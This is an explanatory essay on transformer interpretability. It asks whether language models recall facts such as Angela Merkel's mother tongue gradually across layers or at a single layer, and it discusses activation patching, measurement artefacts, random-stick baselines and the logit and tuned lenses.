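# Whether language models recall facts gradually across layers or at a single point

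## How a transformer recalls a fact, and the question about it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a competent model continues with "German". That word is not in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this factual recall, as opposed to copying an answer from the prompt. They divide such a fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an answer (German), though many papers call the subject an "entity" and the answer an "attribute" or "object".

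These language models are transformers, which pass the prompt through a stack of layers in order. The models that researchers usually study the internals of have a few dozen layers. The question is where in the stack the answer "German" comes from. On the gradual account, many layers each add part of what the answer needs. On the step account, recall happens at an identifiable layer, and the model's internal state gives the answer only after that layer.

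Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the term "retrieval" "not well defined" in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, which uses the Merkel prompt as its running example. The term could mean an accumulation of information across a range of layers, or a discrete state, the point at which the representation has become rich enough to elicit the right answer. The disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about what happens inside the network. Separating the two requires knowing how a transformer gets from a prompt to a token.

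### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The two GPT models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name may take several. For example, "Pietro Mennea" is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". If every word of the Merkel prompt counts as one token, the prompt has seven positions: The, mother, tongue, of, Angela, Merkel, is. The two that matter most are the subject position, which is the last token of the subject's name (here "Merkel"), and the final position, which is the last token of the prompt (here "is"). The model produces the answer from the final position.

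At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (hundreds in small models, tens of thousands in the largest). It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model simply looks up. Every layer then adds two things to it, the output of an attention sublayer and the output of an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Writing $h_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$:

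$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{l}$ the MLP output. Nothing overwrites the old vector. Written out to the top layer $L$, the recursion becomes one long sum:

$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds available to later layers unless one of them removes it. A state is the residual stream at one position after one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Hochman and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, so the seven-token Merkel prompt produces 224 states, not counting the embeddings. Every experiment in this field selects some of those states and tests what they contain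 or what they do.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the directions in the vector's space to sliders, each standing for a property that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Attention and MLPs both move these sliders, but they get their information from different places.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a receiving position $i$, each head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from the states at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Leaving out some normalisation:

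$$a_i^{l} = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_j^{l-1}$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads and in what form it writes it. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets information travel only from left to right. The position of "is" can receive information from "Merkel", and "Merkel" can receive it from "mother tongue", but no state at "mother" depends on whose mother tongue is at issue. As Geva and colleagues point out, only attention carries information across positions. Anything about Merkel that influences the state at "is" must therefore have come through attention.

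An MLP transforms one position at a time, without access to the others. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m_i^{l} = W_{\text{out}}\;\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\left(h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}\right)\right)$$

(Some models, such as GPT-J, run the two sublayers in parallel, so the MLP's input doesn't include $a_i^{l}$ from the same layer.) Much of the literature treats the MLP's matrices as the main store of facts. In Beckmann's idealised example, an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP's first matrix responds to the two names occurring together, and its second matrix adds vectors for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In real models, however, a property rarely has a dedicated neuron, and attention heads can also store facts in their weights.

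After the last layer, the model takes the state at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens were in play and that "German" had a logit of 15, "English" 12 and "French" 11. "German" would then get about 94 per cent of the probability and "English" a little under 5. Most experiments on recall take the highest-scoring token as the model's answer. That token may be only the beginning of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington", which is why Hochman and colleagues confine themselves to answers one token long.

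The transformer's architecture doesn't settle whether recall is gradual or happens at a single point. Every layer adds something to the running sum, but most of what a layer adds may have nothing to do with Merkel's language, and the part that matters could still come from one layer. A sudden change in the top token wouldn't show that recall happens at a single point either, because "German" has to overtake the other tokens at some depth even if its score rises by equal amounts at every layer.

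### The usual outline of recall

Most work on fact recall starts from a three-step outline that Geva and colleagues drew from experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J. The first step is enrichment, in which the state at the subject position takes on many properties of the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. This happens in the early layers, mostly through MLPs. Next, attention carries information about the relation to the final position. Last, at the final position, attention heads in the upper layers extract from the enriched subject state the one property that fits the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe a "canonical picture" along these lines.

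For the Merkel prompt, the steps would run roughly as follows. Attention brings information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", so that the state there can represent one particular person rather than anyone with that surname. MLPs at the same position add what the weights associate with her, such as German, chancellor, physics and Berlin. Meanwhile, the state at "is" comes to encode, in effect, that the next word should be a language. In higher layers, heads at "is" attend strongly to the position of "Merkel" and write into the final state a vector that raises the logit of "German" above those of the other languages. The top layers may adjust the scores further before the model outputs the token.

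Word order complicates this. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the subject, so attention can bring it to the subject position during enrichment, and the state at "Merkel" could in principle specialise in languages from early on. This is impossible in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is". Under a causal mask, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts it, a subject position "cannot see a relation to its right", so the state at "Merkel" is the same whether the prompt goes on to her mother tongue, her party or her birthplace. Hochman and colleagues note that, with this order, some of the lookup can also happen later in the prompt, at the positions of the relation and at the final position. Two experiments on the same fact may therefore measure rather different things if one puts the relation first and the other puts it last.

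There are other reasons to treat the outline as a first approximation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the standard tests repeated on several model families. In Qwen-based models, the earliest attention layers contributed more at the subject position than the MLPs did, the reverse of the GPT pattern. The outline also assumes that a subject and relation determine a single answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) points to prompts like "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. It reports that when the prompt included a year, the year influenced the answer by two routes at once, through the state at the subject position and directly through attention from the final position.

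Even where the outline holds, two events in it could reasonably be called "retrieval". In the first, the state at the subject position comes to carry "German". In the second, "German" reaches the final position and becomes the leading candidate there. Either could be gradual and the other sudden, so the question has to specify the subject position or the final position. For a given model and prompt, does the state at that position go from not giving the answer to giving it at a single layer, or do many layers each bring it part of the way?

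### Activation patching

The standard way to answer that question is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run of the model with a state from another run and records whether the output changes. Looking at states alone is not enough, because a state can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

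Hochman and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts. "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" yields "German", and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" yields "English". The experimenter runs the Merkel prompt and saves the state at "Merkel" after layer 9, for example. They then run the Gates prompt, replace the state at "Gates" after layer 9 with the saved one, and let the computation continue. This changes the later computations that depend on the replaced state, both at that position and at the positions after it. If the model answers "German", the saved state contained enough information about Merkel to produce that answer. If it still answers "English", either the state lacked something or the replacement came too late, after the necessary information from the Gates states had already reached the final position. Often the effect is partial, and the logit of "German" rises and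 that of "English" falls without changing the top token. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and plots the effect against depth.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Both names should have the same number of tokens and stand at the same positions, or the patch will land in the wrong place. In the lowest layers, attention has not yet combined the first name with the surname, so patching only the last token of the name effectively turns the receiving prompt into one about "Bill Merkel". Hochman and colleagues avoid this by patching all the tokens of the name together.

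The pair also limits what the test can find. Both prompts ask for a mother tongue, so the patch detects whatever distinguishes Merkel from Gates but misses any component that only establishes that the answer should be a language. Finding that component would require keeping Merkel and changing the relation, for instance to her birthplace. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result depends on the prompts used and supports no claim about other kinds of prompts.

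### Necessary and sufficient

Patching can run in two directions. Putting a Merkel state into the Gates run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce "German". Putting a Gates state into the Merkel run tests whether the state it replaces was necessary, since the model should stop answering "German" if it was. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

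Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose the model outputs "German" only if layers 3 and 5 both contribute (an AND gate). Supplying the Merkel contribution of either layer alone to the Gates run has no effect, so a sufficiency test of single contributions misses both layers. A necessity test finds both, because spoiling either one destroys the answer. Now suppose either layer can supply the answer alone (an OR gate). The sufficiency test finds both layers and the necessity test finds neither, because when the experimenter spoils one layer, the other makes up for it. This second arrangement occurs in practice. They cite work on components that become active when others fail, in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A layer that looks dispensable when removed may therefore have contributed much of the answer in the undisturbed run.

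Patching a whole state, rather than a single contribution, cannot by itself decide between the two accounts. A state is a running sum, so the state saved after layer 9 of the Merkel run includes everything that the layers up to 9 have added at that position. Suppose the patch yields "English" at layer 8 and "German" from layer 9 onwards. Layer 9 may have retrieved the fact, as the step account holds, or nine layers may each have contributed a little, with the ninth adding just enough to change the answer, as the gradual account holds. A sharp change in a sufficiency test shows when enough information had accumulated, but not which layer supplied it. Finding that out also requires removing layers, and the backups make the results of removal harder to interpret.

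An ordinary patch is also a lenient test of sufficiency, because later layers can keep processing the transplanted state. The model may output "German" even if the state was unfinished when the experimenter moved it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a transplanted state may also fail because it does not fit the run it is moved into, even though it worked in its original run. It recommends relying on a combination of interventions (restoring, removing, transplanting unrelated states as a control, trying new prompts) rather than any single one.

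### What depends on the answer

Whether recall is gradual or happens at a single point matters for editing and monitoring models. Methods such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) correct a fact by changing the weights of one chosen MLP layer, which makes most sense if the fact is stored in a particular place. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024) recounts later work that found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. Someone who monitors a middle layer to predict a model's output needs to know whether the answer has been settled by that layer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that monitors should distinguish information that is available somewhere in the network from information that already controls the output, because a middle layer may hold the first without the second.

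## Deciding what counts as retrieval and what counts as a step

Before running any test, an experimenter has to decide which event counts as retrieval and what shape of curve counts as a step, because these choices can determine the result. In the same run of the same model, retrieval can appear in the first third of the network or in the last third, depending on the event chosen. The way the experimenter scores and averages can also make an even rise look like a sharp step, or a set of sharp steps look like an even rise.

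### Four candidates for the word "retrieval"

In the Merkel prompt, the state at "Merkel" becomes sufficient once the model can answer "German" without further computation at that position. Hochman and colleagues test for this by copying the state after a given layer into all the higher layers at the same position and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

The answer becomes decodable at the final position once a method outside the model can identify it from the state there. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses other questions to compute an average state for each possible answer, then assigns each state the answer whose average is nearest.

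The state at the final position controls the answer once copying it into another prompt makes the model give the original prompt's answer. Agarwal copies the final state from a prompt about Japan's capital into a prompt about France's, and counts a success when the model outputs "Tokyo".

"German" becomes the final choice once its selection margin (its logit minus the logit of its strongest competitor) turns positive and stays positive. Middle layers don't produce logits, so the researcher first has to translate a layer's state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a translator trained separately for each layer.

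For a Llama model with 32 layers, a plausible timetable for the Merkel prompt looks like this:

| Event | Position | Layer | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "German" is sufficient | "Merkel" | 9 | Hochman and colleagues, for this prompt |
| "German" is decodable | "is" | 15 | Rana's onset layer for Llama 3.1 8B, over many questions |
| "German" is in control | "is" | 20 | Agarwal's onset layer for Llama 3 8B, over eight types of prompt |
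| "German" wins the choice | "is" | 23 | Invented; for Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues report about 20 for one-token answers and 25 for the first token of longer ones |

The timetable is a composite, and only the first number comes from the Merkel prompt. But it shows how two people could date the retrieval of one fact 14 layers apart without either being wrong. They could also disagree about whether retrieval is gradual or happens in a single layer, because "German" might build up at "Merkel" over nine layers and then reach "is" through attention in just one.

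The last two events can come in either order. Suppose that after layer 20 the state at "is" encodes German in a form that later MLPs turn into a score for the word. Moving that state into another prompt may then make the model output "German", even though a different token still has the highest score after layer 20 in the original run. Suppose instead that "German" already leads by half a logit after layer 18. When the experimenter moves that state into the Gates run, later attention heads still read from "Gates" and may add two logits to "English". In that case, "German" has the highest score in its own run before the state can control the output of the Gates run.

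Decodability also depends on the method used to read the model's states. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested syntax rather than facts, compared a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's states) with the model's own output map. In instruction-tuned models, the probe could decode the structure about ten layers earlier than the output map could. A flexible probe can also do the lookup itself, by learning from its training examples that the state for "Merkel" goes with "German". Rana guards against this by building the averages from questions about one half of the subjects and reading states from questions about the other half. This makes the results more trustworthy, but Rana notes that whether the model uses the decoded information is a separate question.

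### What the two accounts predict

In a 32-layer network, the state at a position changes 32 times, so even the most gradual recall possible would consist of 32 equal steps. The gradual and single-point accounts therefore differ over how unequal the steps are.

If the gradual account is right about an event, a continuous measure of it should rise over many layers, with no single layer accounting for much of the rise. Removing one of the contributing layers should weaken the answer without destroying it. Because the curve is shallow, changing the threshold that defines the onset layer should also shift that layer a long way. On the step account, most of the rise should occur in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Removing that layer or group should destroy the answer unless other components compensate, and the onset layer should stay nearly the same whatever the threshold. The step should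 also appear in individual prompts and under more than one measure.

Researchers sometimes use "sudden" for something different, which is how the rest of the network responds to a changed state. To test this, an experimenter can mix the two states at one layer:

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{Gates}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Merkel}}$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the margin between "German" and "English" may change in proportion (a smooth response), or it may hardly change until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.5 and then reverse abruptly (a switch-like response).

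Neither property implies the other. One layer could write the whole answer into the state, giving a step over depth, even if writing half as much would produce half the margin. Or twenty layers could each push the state a little further towards German, while a later MLP responds only once their combined push exceeds some level. Mixing states at a single layer therefore doesn't show how many layers it took to build them, and a curve over depth doesn't show whether the later layers respond like a switch.

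### An even rise that scores as a step

Suppose that only "German" and "English" are in play and that the margin between them rises evenly from −4 to +4 over nine layers. With two candidates, softmax turns a margin $m$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
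| Probability of "German" | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Top answer | English | English | English | English | tie | German | German | German | German |

Every layer contributes equally, but the top answer changes only once, at layer 6, in the middle of the model. An experimenter who records only the top answer (a top-1 score) would report that the model retrieved the fact at that layer.

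Plotting the probability of the correct answer is better than plotting the top answer, but it also makes the rise look steeper. Between the layer just before the tie and the layer just after it, probability makes 48 per cent of its total rise, while the margin makes only 25 per cent. The difference grows with the size of the margins. If the margin ran from −12 to +12 over the same nine layers, still in equal steps, about 91 per cent of the rise in probability would fall between those two layers. A plot of probabilities for a confident model can therefore look almost as abrupt as a plot of top answers.

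This is a familiar problem in research on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form. If a benchmark records only whether a score $z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then the result

$$A = \mathbf{1}\{z > \tau\}$$

jumps from 0 to 1 even when $z$ grows as slowly as the logarithm of the model's size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with the argument that emergent abilities are artefacts of such metrics. It accepts this for some of the reported cases but not for all, because other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including the losses on single examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers one such case. It compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points, and their exact-match scores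 fell into separate clusters. When it replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any one token, the clusters remained.

All of that concerns training and model size, but the same arithmetic applies to depth. The top answer can flip whether recall is gradual or happens at a single point, but a jump that still appears in the margin is evidence for a step.

### Steps that average into a ramp

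Averaging over prompts can produce the opposite error by making sudden changes look gradual. If ten prompts each switch from wrong to right in a single layer, the first at layer 11, the second at layer 12, and so on up to layer 20, the share of right answers rises in a straight line from 0 at layer 10 to 1 at layer 20. Ten prompts that each moved a tenth of the way to the right answer at every layer would give the same line.

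Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual learning curves can produce the same mean curve. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the average learning curve looked continuous, but each mouse improved rather quickly, at its own time.

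Looking at single cases doesn't always settle the matter, though. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the ramps in averaged recordings come from ramps or steps in the individual trials. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports fitting both shapes to single trials. A ramp fitted about half of them best and a step the other half, and only other kinds of evidence favoured ramps. Researchers working on a language model have an advantage, because running the same prompt twice gives essentially the same states. Their uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and patches, which they can vary.

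Real prompts differ in timing. Hochman and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's state became sufficient at layer 4.61 on average, but at layer 15 or even 20 for some prompts. Averaging over such prompts would produce a gradual curve even if each prompt's own curve had a sharp step.

A jump in an average of yes-or-no scores is more informative than a flip in one prompt. In Rana's test of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions whose answer was readable rose from 32 per cent after layer 14 to 71 per cent after layer 15. Each question counts as readable or not, so the score has the same defect as a top-1 score. But if every question's underlying score had climbed slowly, from its own starting point and at its own pace, the questions should have crossed the threshold at many different layers. Instead, a net increase of about 39 per cent of the questions crossed it at layer 15. Either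 that layer adds much more than its neighbours, or the questions were all unusually close to the threshold when they reached it. A continuous measure is needed to distinguish these two explanations.

### The largest jump in a random curve

Even if the researcher uses a continuous measure and looks at each prompt separately, chance alone would produce one layer out of 32 that accounts for 13 per cent of the rise. That is about four times an even share of 3.1 per cent.

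Imagine the whole rise as a stick, cut at random into 32 pieces, with every possible set of lengths equally likely. The longest of $n$ such pieces has an expected length of

$$\frac{H_n}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For $n = 32$ this is $4.06/32$, or 12.7 per cent. CrowdMath (2018), in *The Broken Stick Project*, a research project for high-school students, gives a short proof. Sort the pieces from the longest, $s_1$, to the shortest, $s_n$, and let $x_i$ be the amount by which $s_i$ exceeds the next piece down, with $x_n = s_n$. The longest piece is then $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$. Since $x_i$ forms part of the $i$ longest pieces, the whole stick is

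$$x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + \dots + n x_n = 1$$

Write $y_i = i x_i$. The $y_i$ add up to 1 and behave like the pieces of another randomly cut stick, so each of them averages $1/n$. So $x_i$ averages $1/(in)$, and adding these up gives the formula.

The length of the longest piece varies from one cut to the next, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points for 32 pieces, according to the variance formula in the same work. A result in an appendix to *Contamination of transient gravitational waves in LISA data by gaps and glitches* (2025), an astronomy paper, implies that any given piece of 32 exceeds length $x$ with probability $(1-x)^{31}$. Multiplying this by 32 for $x = 0.19$ shows that the chance of the longest piece exceeding 0.19 is at most a little under 5 per cent. A layer chosen because it is the largest in its curve should therefore account for about 19 per cent of the rise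 before it counts as more than luck. Statisticians already use the random stick this way in principal component analysis, which breaks the variation in a dataset into components. According to RDocumentation, a standard recommendation is to keep components only as long as they are larger than the corresponding random pieces.

The risk of finding a false step is greatest when a researcher tries to correct for averaging by aligning the prompts. Because prompts switch at different layers, the researcher shifts each curve so that its largest jump is at zero, then takes the mean. Doing this with randomly cut curves produces a jump of 12.7 per cent at zero and about 2.8 per cent at each of the other layers. The procedure creates this apparent step by selecting the largest piece of every curve.

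To avoid this, a researcher can choose the layer in one set of data and measure the jump in another. For example, they could find the layer with the largest jump for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and then measure the jump at the same layer for a rewording. If the pieces were random, the second jump would average 3.1 per cent, the even share, whereas a step that belongs to the fact would reappear. Rana similarly chooses the onset layer from the training questions and reports the jump on the test questions.

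### Measures of sharpness

Two numbers describe most of what matters about the shape of a curve. Let $z_l$ be a continuous score after layer $l$, such as the margin, with $z_0$ its value before the first layer and $z_L$ its value after the last. The share of the rise that belongs to layer $l$ is

$$s_l = \frac{z_l - z_{l-1}}{z_L - z_0}$$

and the largest of these shares shows how much a single layer contributes. The width is the number of layers between the point where the curve has covered 10 per cent of the rise and the point where it has covered 90 per cent, with straight lines drawn between layers. Here are both numbers for the made-up examples above:

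| Curve | Largest share | Width in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin rising evenly over nine layers | 12.5% | 6.4 |
| Probability from the same margin | 24% | 4.1 |
| Top answer from the same margin | 100% | 0.8 |
| One of the ten switching prompts | 100% | 0.8 |
| Average of the ten switching prompts | 10% | 8.0 |

Judged by its top answer, a steady rise gets the same two numbers as a prompt that really switches. Only the continuous score behind the top answer distinguishes them, so a paper that plots a thresholded score should also plot a continuous one. Similarly, the last two rows show why a paper that reports an average should also show some per-prompt curves, or at least the distribution of per-prompt widths.

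Describing a curve requires both the largest share and the width. If half of a rise occurs in layer 5 and the other half in layer 25, the largest share is 50 per cent, which suggests a step, but the width is more than 20 layers. If three neighbouring layers contribute a third each, the largest share is smaller, but the width is only 2.4 layers. The second case is close to what the step account describes. The first doesn't fit either account well, because the whole rise occurs in two widely separated layers.

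Margins in real models sometimes fall before they rise, which makes some shares negative and can push others above 100 per cent. The random stick has no negative pieces, so it no longer applies in these cases and the researcher has to simulate a suitable comparison instead. The strongest competitor can also change from layer to layer, which puts kinks in the margin that have nothing to do with "German". Plotting a second curve against one fixed competitor, such as "English", shows whether this has happened.

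Rana's study reports both kinds of measure. The readable share jumps in one layer. The continuous measure, "tightness", compares the distance between groups of questions with different answers to the scatter within each group. Across the four models, the step into the onset layer and the step out of it together accounted for 16 to 32 per cent of the rise in tightness (on a logarithmic scale), whereas two steps of an even rise would have accounted for 5 to 13 per cent. Tightness then kept rising for about ten more layers. So the rise is somewhat concentrated at the onset, but much less than it appears from the readable share alone.

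Comparing the result with an even share also makes it look stronger than it is. In a 32-layer model, the largest of 32 random pieces and an average neighbour would together carry about 15.5 per cent, close to the bottom of Rana's range. That comparison is probably too strict, because Rana located the onset using the readable share and did not search for the largest jump in tightness. A fair chance baseline lies somewhere between the even share and 15.5 per cent, and only the upper part of Rana's range is clearly above it.

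### Why there is always a first layer

If a condition holds at a model's last layer, there must be a first layer at which it holds, whether retrieval is gradual or sudden. Many papers report that first layer, and readers easily take it for the place where retrieval happens.

Hochman and colleagues define the sufficient layer as the lowest layer whose state they can copy upwards at the subject position without changing the model's answer. The top layer has no layers above it to copy into, so the answer cannot change there. Since they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, every prompt has a sufficient layer, whether the state built up evenly or all at once. Layer 9 for the Merkel prompt therefore marks where the build-up ends and is not evidence of a step. Evidence of a step would be "German" losing by a wide margin when they freeze the name at layer 8 and winning by a wide margin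 when they freeze it at layer 9.

First crossings also come too early when a measure is noisy. Suppose the answer is absent from the first ten layers, but the measure has a 5 per cent chance at each one of passing the threshold by accident. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. Agarwal guards against this by requiring the measure to pass the threshold at two tested layers in a row. Gupta and colleagues record the layer at which the answer first reaches a given rank and, as a check, the layer at which it does so for the last time. They find similar patterns with both.

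Moving the threshold turns an onset layer into a rough measure of sharpness. Agarwal's results for Llama 3 8B show what this looks like. One curve gives the share of patches that transfer the relation (so that a prompt about France's capital yields "French"), and the other gives the share that transfer the answer ("Tokyo"):

| Threshold | Onset for the relation | Onset for the answer |
|---|---|---|
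| 0.2 | layer 4 | layer 18 |
| 0.3 | layer 6 | layer 20 |
| 0.4 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| 0.5 | layer 14 | layer 20 |

Changing the threshold moves the onset for the relation by ten layers, so any single number for it reflects the threshold at least as much as the model. The onset for the answer moves by only two layers, the smallest shift detectable because Agarwal tested every other layer. In Qwen2.5 3B, it stays at layer 32 for all four thresholds. This supports the view that the answer takes over fairly sharply at the final position, but the curves are averages of yes-or-no outcomes. They show that prompts of different types switch at nearly the same depth, but they don't show how abruptly the state changes within one prompt.

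### What it would mean to explain a lookup

Even perfect curves would show only when the answer becomes available. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in 2023 what it would mean to explain how a network finds it. They had narrowed the lookup of athletes' sports down to five MLP layers but could not explain how those layers did it. In the fourth post of their series on the subject, they argue that for arbitrary facts there may be no further explanation of the usual kind.

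Their argument rests on the difference between memorising and generalising. In a pure memorisation task, examples already seen don't help with a new one. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers, for example, does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. They call a property that many inputs share a macrofeature, and a property of one input or a tiny group, such as being LeBron James, a microfeature. If a macrofeature available before the lookup helped to predict the answer, the task would allow generalisation, so a pure memorisation task has no helpful macrofeatures for the intermediate states to represent. That leaves weighted mixtures of microfeatures, such as a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other arbitrary values for everyone else. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of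 these tables, which training has adjusted until the totals are correct.

On this view, the state halfway through a lookup need not look like half an answer. If each neuron in the tables added a similar, small amount of support for "German", the margin would climb layer by layer, but the layers can also combine information in a way that keeps the margin flat until the end. Suppose there are four people, A, B, C and D, and only A and D speak German. Layer 3 writes into the state whether the person is one of A and B, and layer 6 writes whether the person is one of A and C. Either piece of information alone leaves the odds of German at fifty-fifty. Layer 9 combines them and writes "German" if both are true (A) or both are false (D). Any measure of how strongly the state favours "German" would stay flat through layer 8 and rise only at layer 9, yet removing layer 3 or layer 6 would ruin the answer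 as surely as removing layer 9.

Both accounts, as people usually word them, are true of this network. Several layers each add part of what the answer needs, and the state does not give the answer until an identifiable layer.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that pure memorisation is an ideal case, and they place many real lookups in a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are their example, because adding "s" usually works but the exceptions have to be memorised. Agarwal's averages cover eight types of prompt, including plurals and past tenses, so they mix recalling facts with applying rules.

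A model could answer the Merkel prompt by guessing, because "Angela Merkel" looks like a German name. In Rana's questions, a vector built only from the spelling of the question identified the model's answer in 11 to 18 per cent of cases, against 6 to 8 per cent for shuffled answers. The model's own states did better than that vector well before the onset layer, possibly because they already carried associations with the name. An early rise in the score for "German" may therefore reflect a guess from the name rather than recall, and a curve that combines the two will look more gradual than the recall was. Prompts about people whose names suggest the wrong language would help separate guessing from recall.

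Facts about one person also tend to be correlated. Someone who was born in Hamburg and governed Germany very probably speaks German, so a network can store such facts more efficiently together than one by one. Nanda and colleagues accept that in such cases there are macrofeatures worth looking for inside the network. For Merkel, the obvious candidate is her country. If "Germany" could be decoded at her name some layers before "German", and removing "Germany" also removed "German", then at least part of this lookup would have an intermediate stage that a person could understand.

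## Reading the answer from each layer through the vocabulary

The logit lens is the way to look for "German" inside the network that takes the least compute. It puts the state at "is" after a middle layer through the model's output step, as if no layers were left. A single run, without patching, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Its trained successor, the tuned lens, can give a very different picture of the same layer.

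### The logit lens and its bias

At the top of the network, the model normalises the final state, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{L})$$

The logit lens does the same with the state after an earlier layer $l$:

$$z^{l} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})$$

Since $h^L$ is $h^l$ plus everything the later layers add, this gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

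This prediction may not make sense, because nobody trained the model to stop at layer 12. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, worked fairly well on GPT-2, where the predictions approached the final one more or less steadily with depth. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. For the Merkel prompt, the lens would then predict that the word after "is" is another "is".

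Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large amount of text, once at the final layer ($p$) and once through the lens at layer $l$ ($q_l$). A lens that was merely uncertain in early layers could still get these averages right. They measured the mismatch in bits:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

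In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the mismatch was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the tokens the model favours get, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The curve for "German" could therefore rise towards the end because a bias against the word fades, rather than because the model is recalling the fact.

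The tuned lens corrects for two things. Later layers add vectors whose average isn't zero, so leaving them out shifts every reading in the same direction. The format of the states also drifts with depth, so the output matrix may misread an early one. Belrose and colleagues therefore give each layer its own translator, a matrix $A_l$ for the change of format and a vector $b_l$ for the missing average:

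$$z^{l} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)$$

They keep the model fixed and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the lens output matches the model's final output as closely as possible on ordinary text. They train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 65 million in all, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. The training target is the model's own output, right or wrong, so training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

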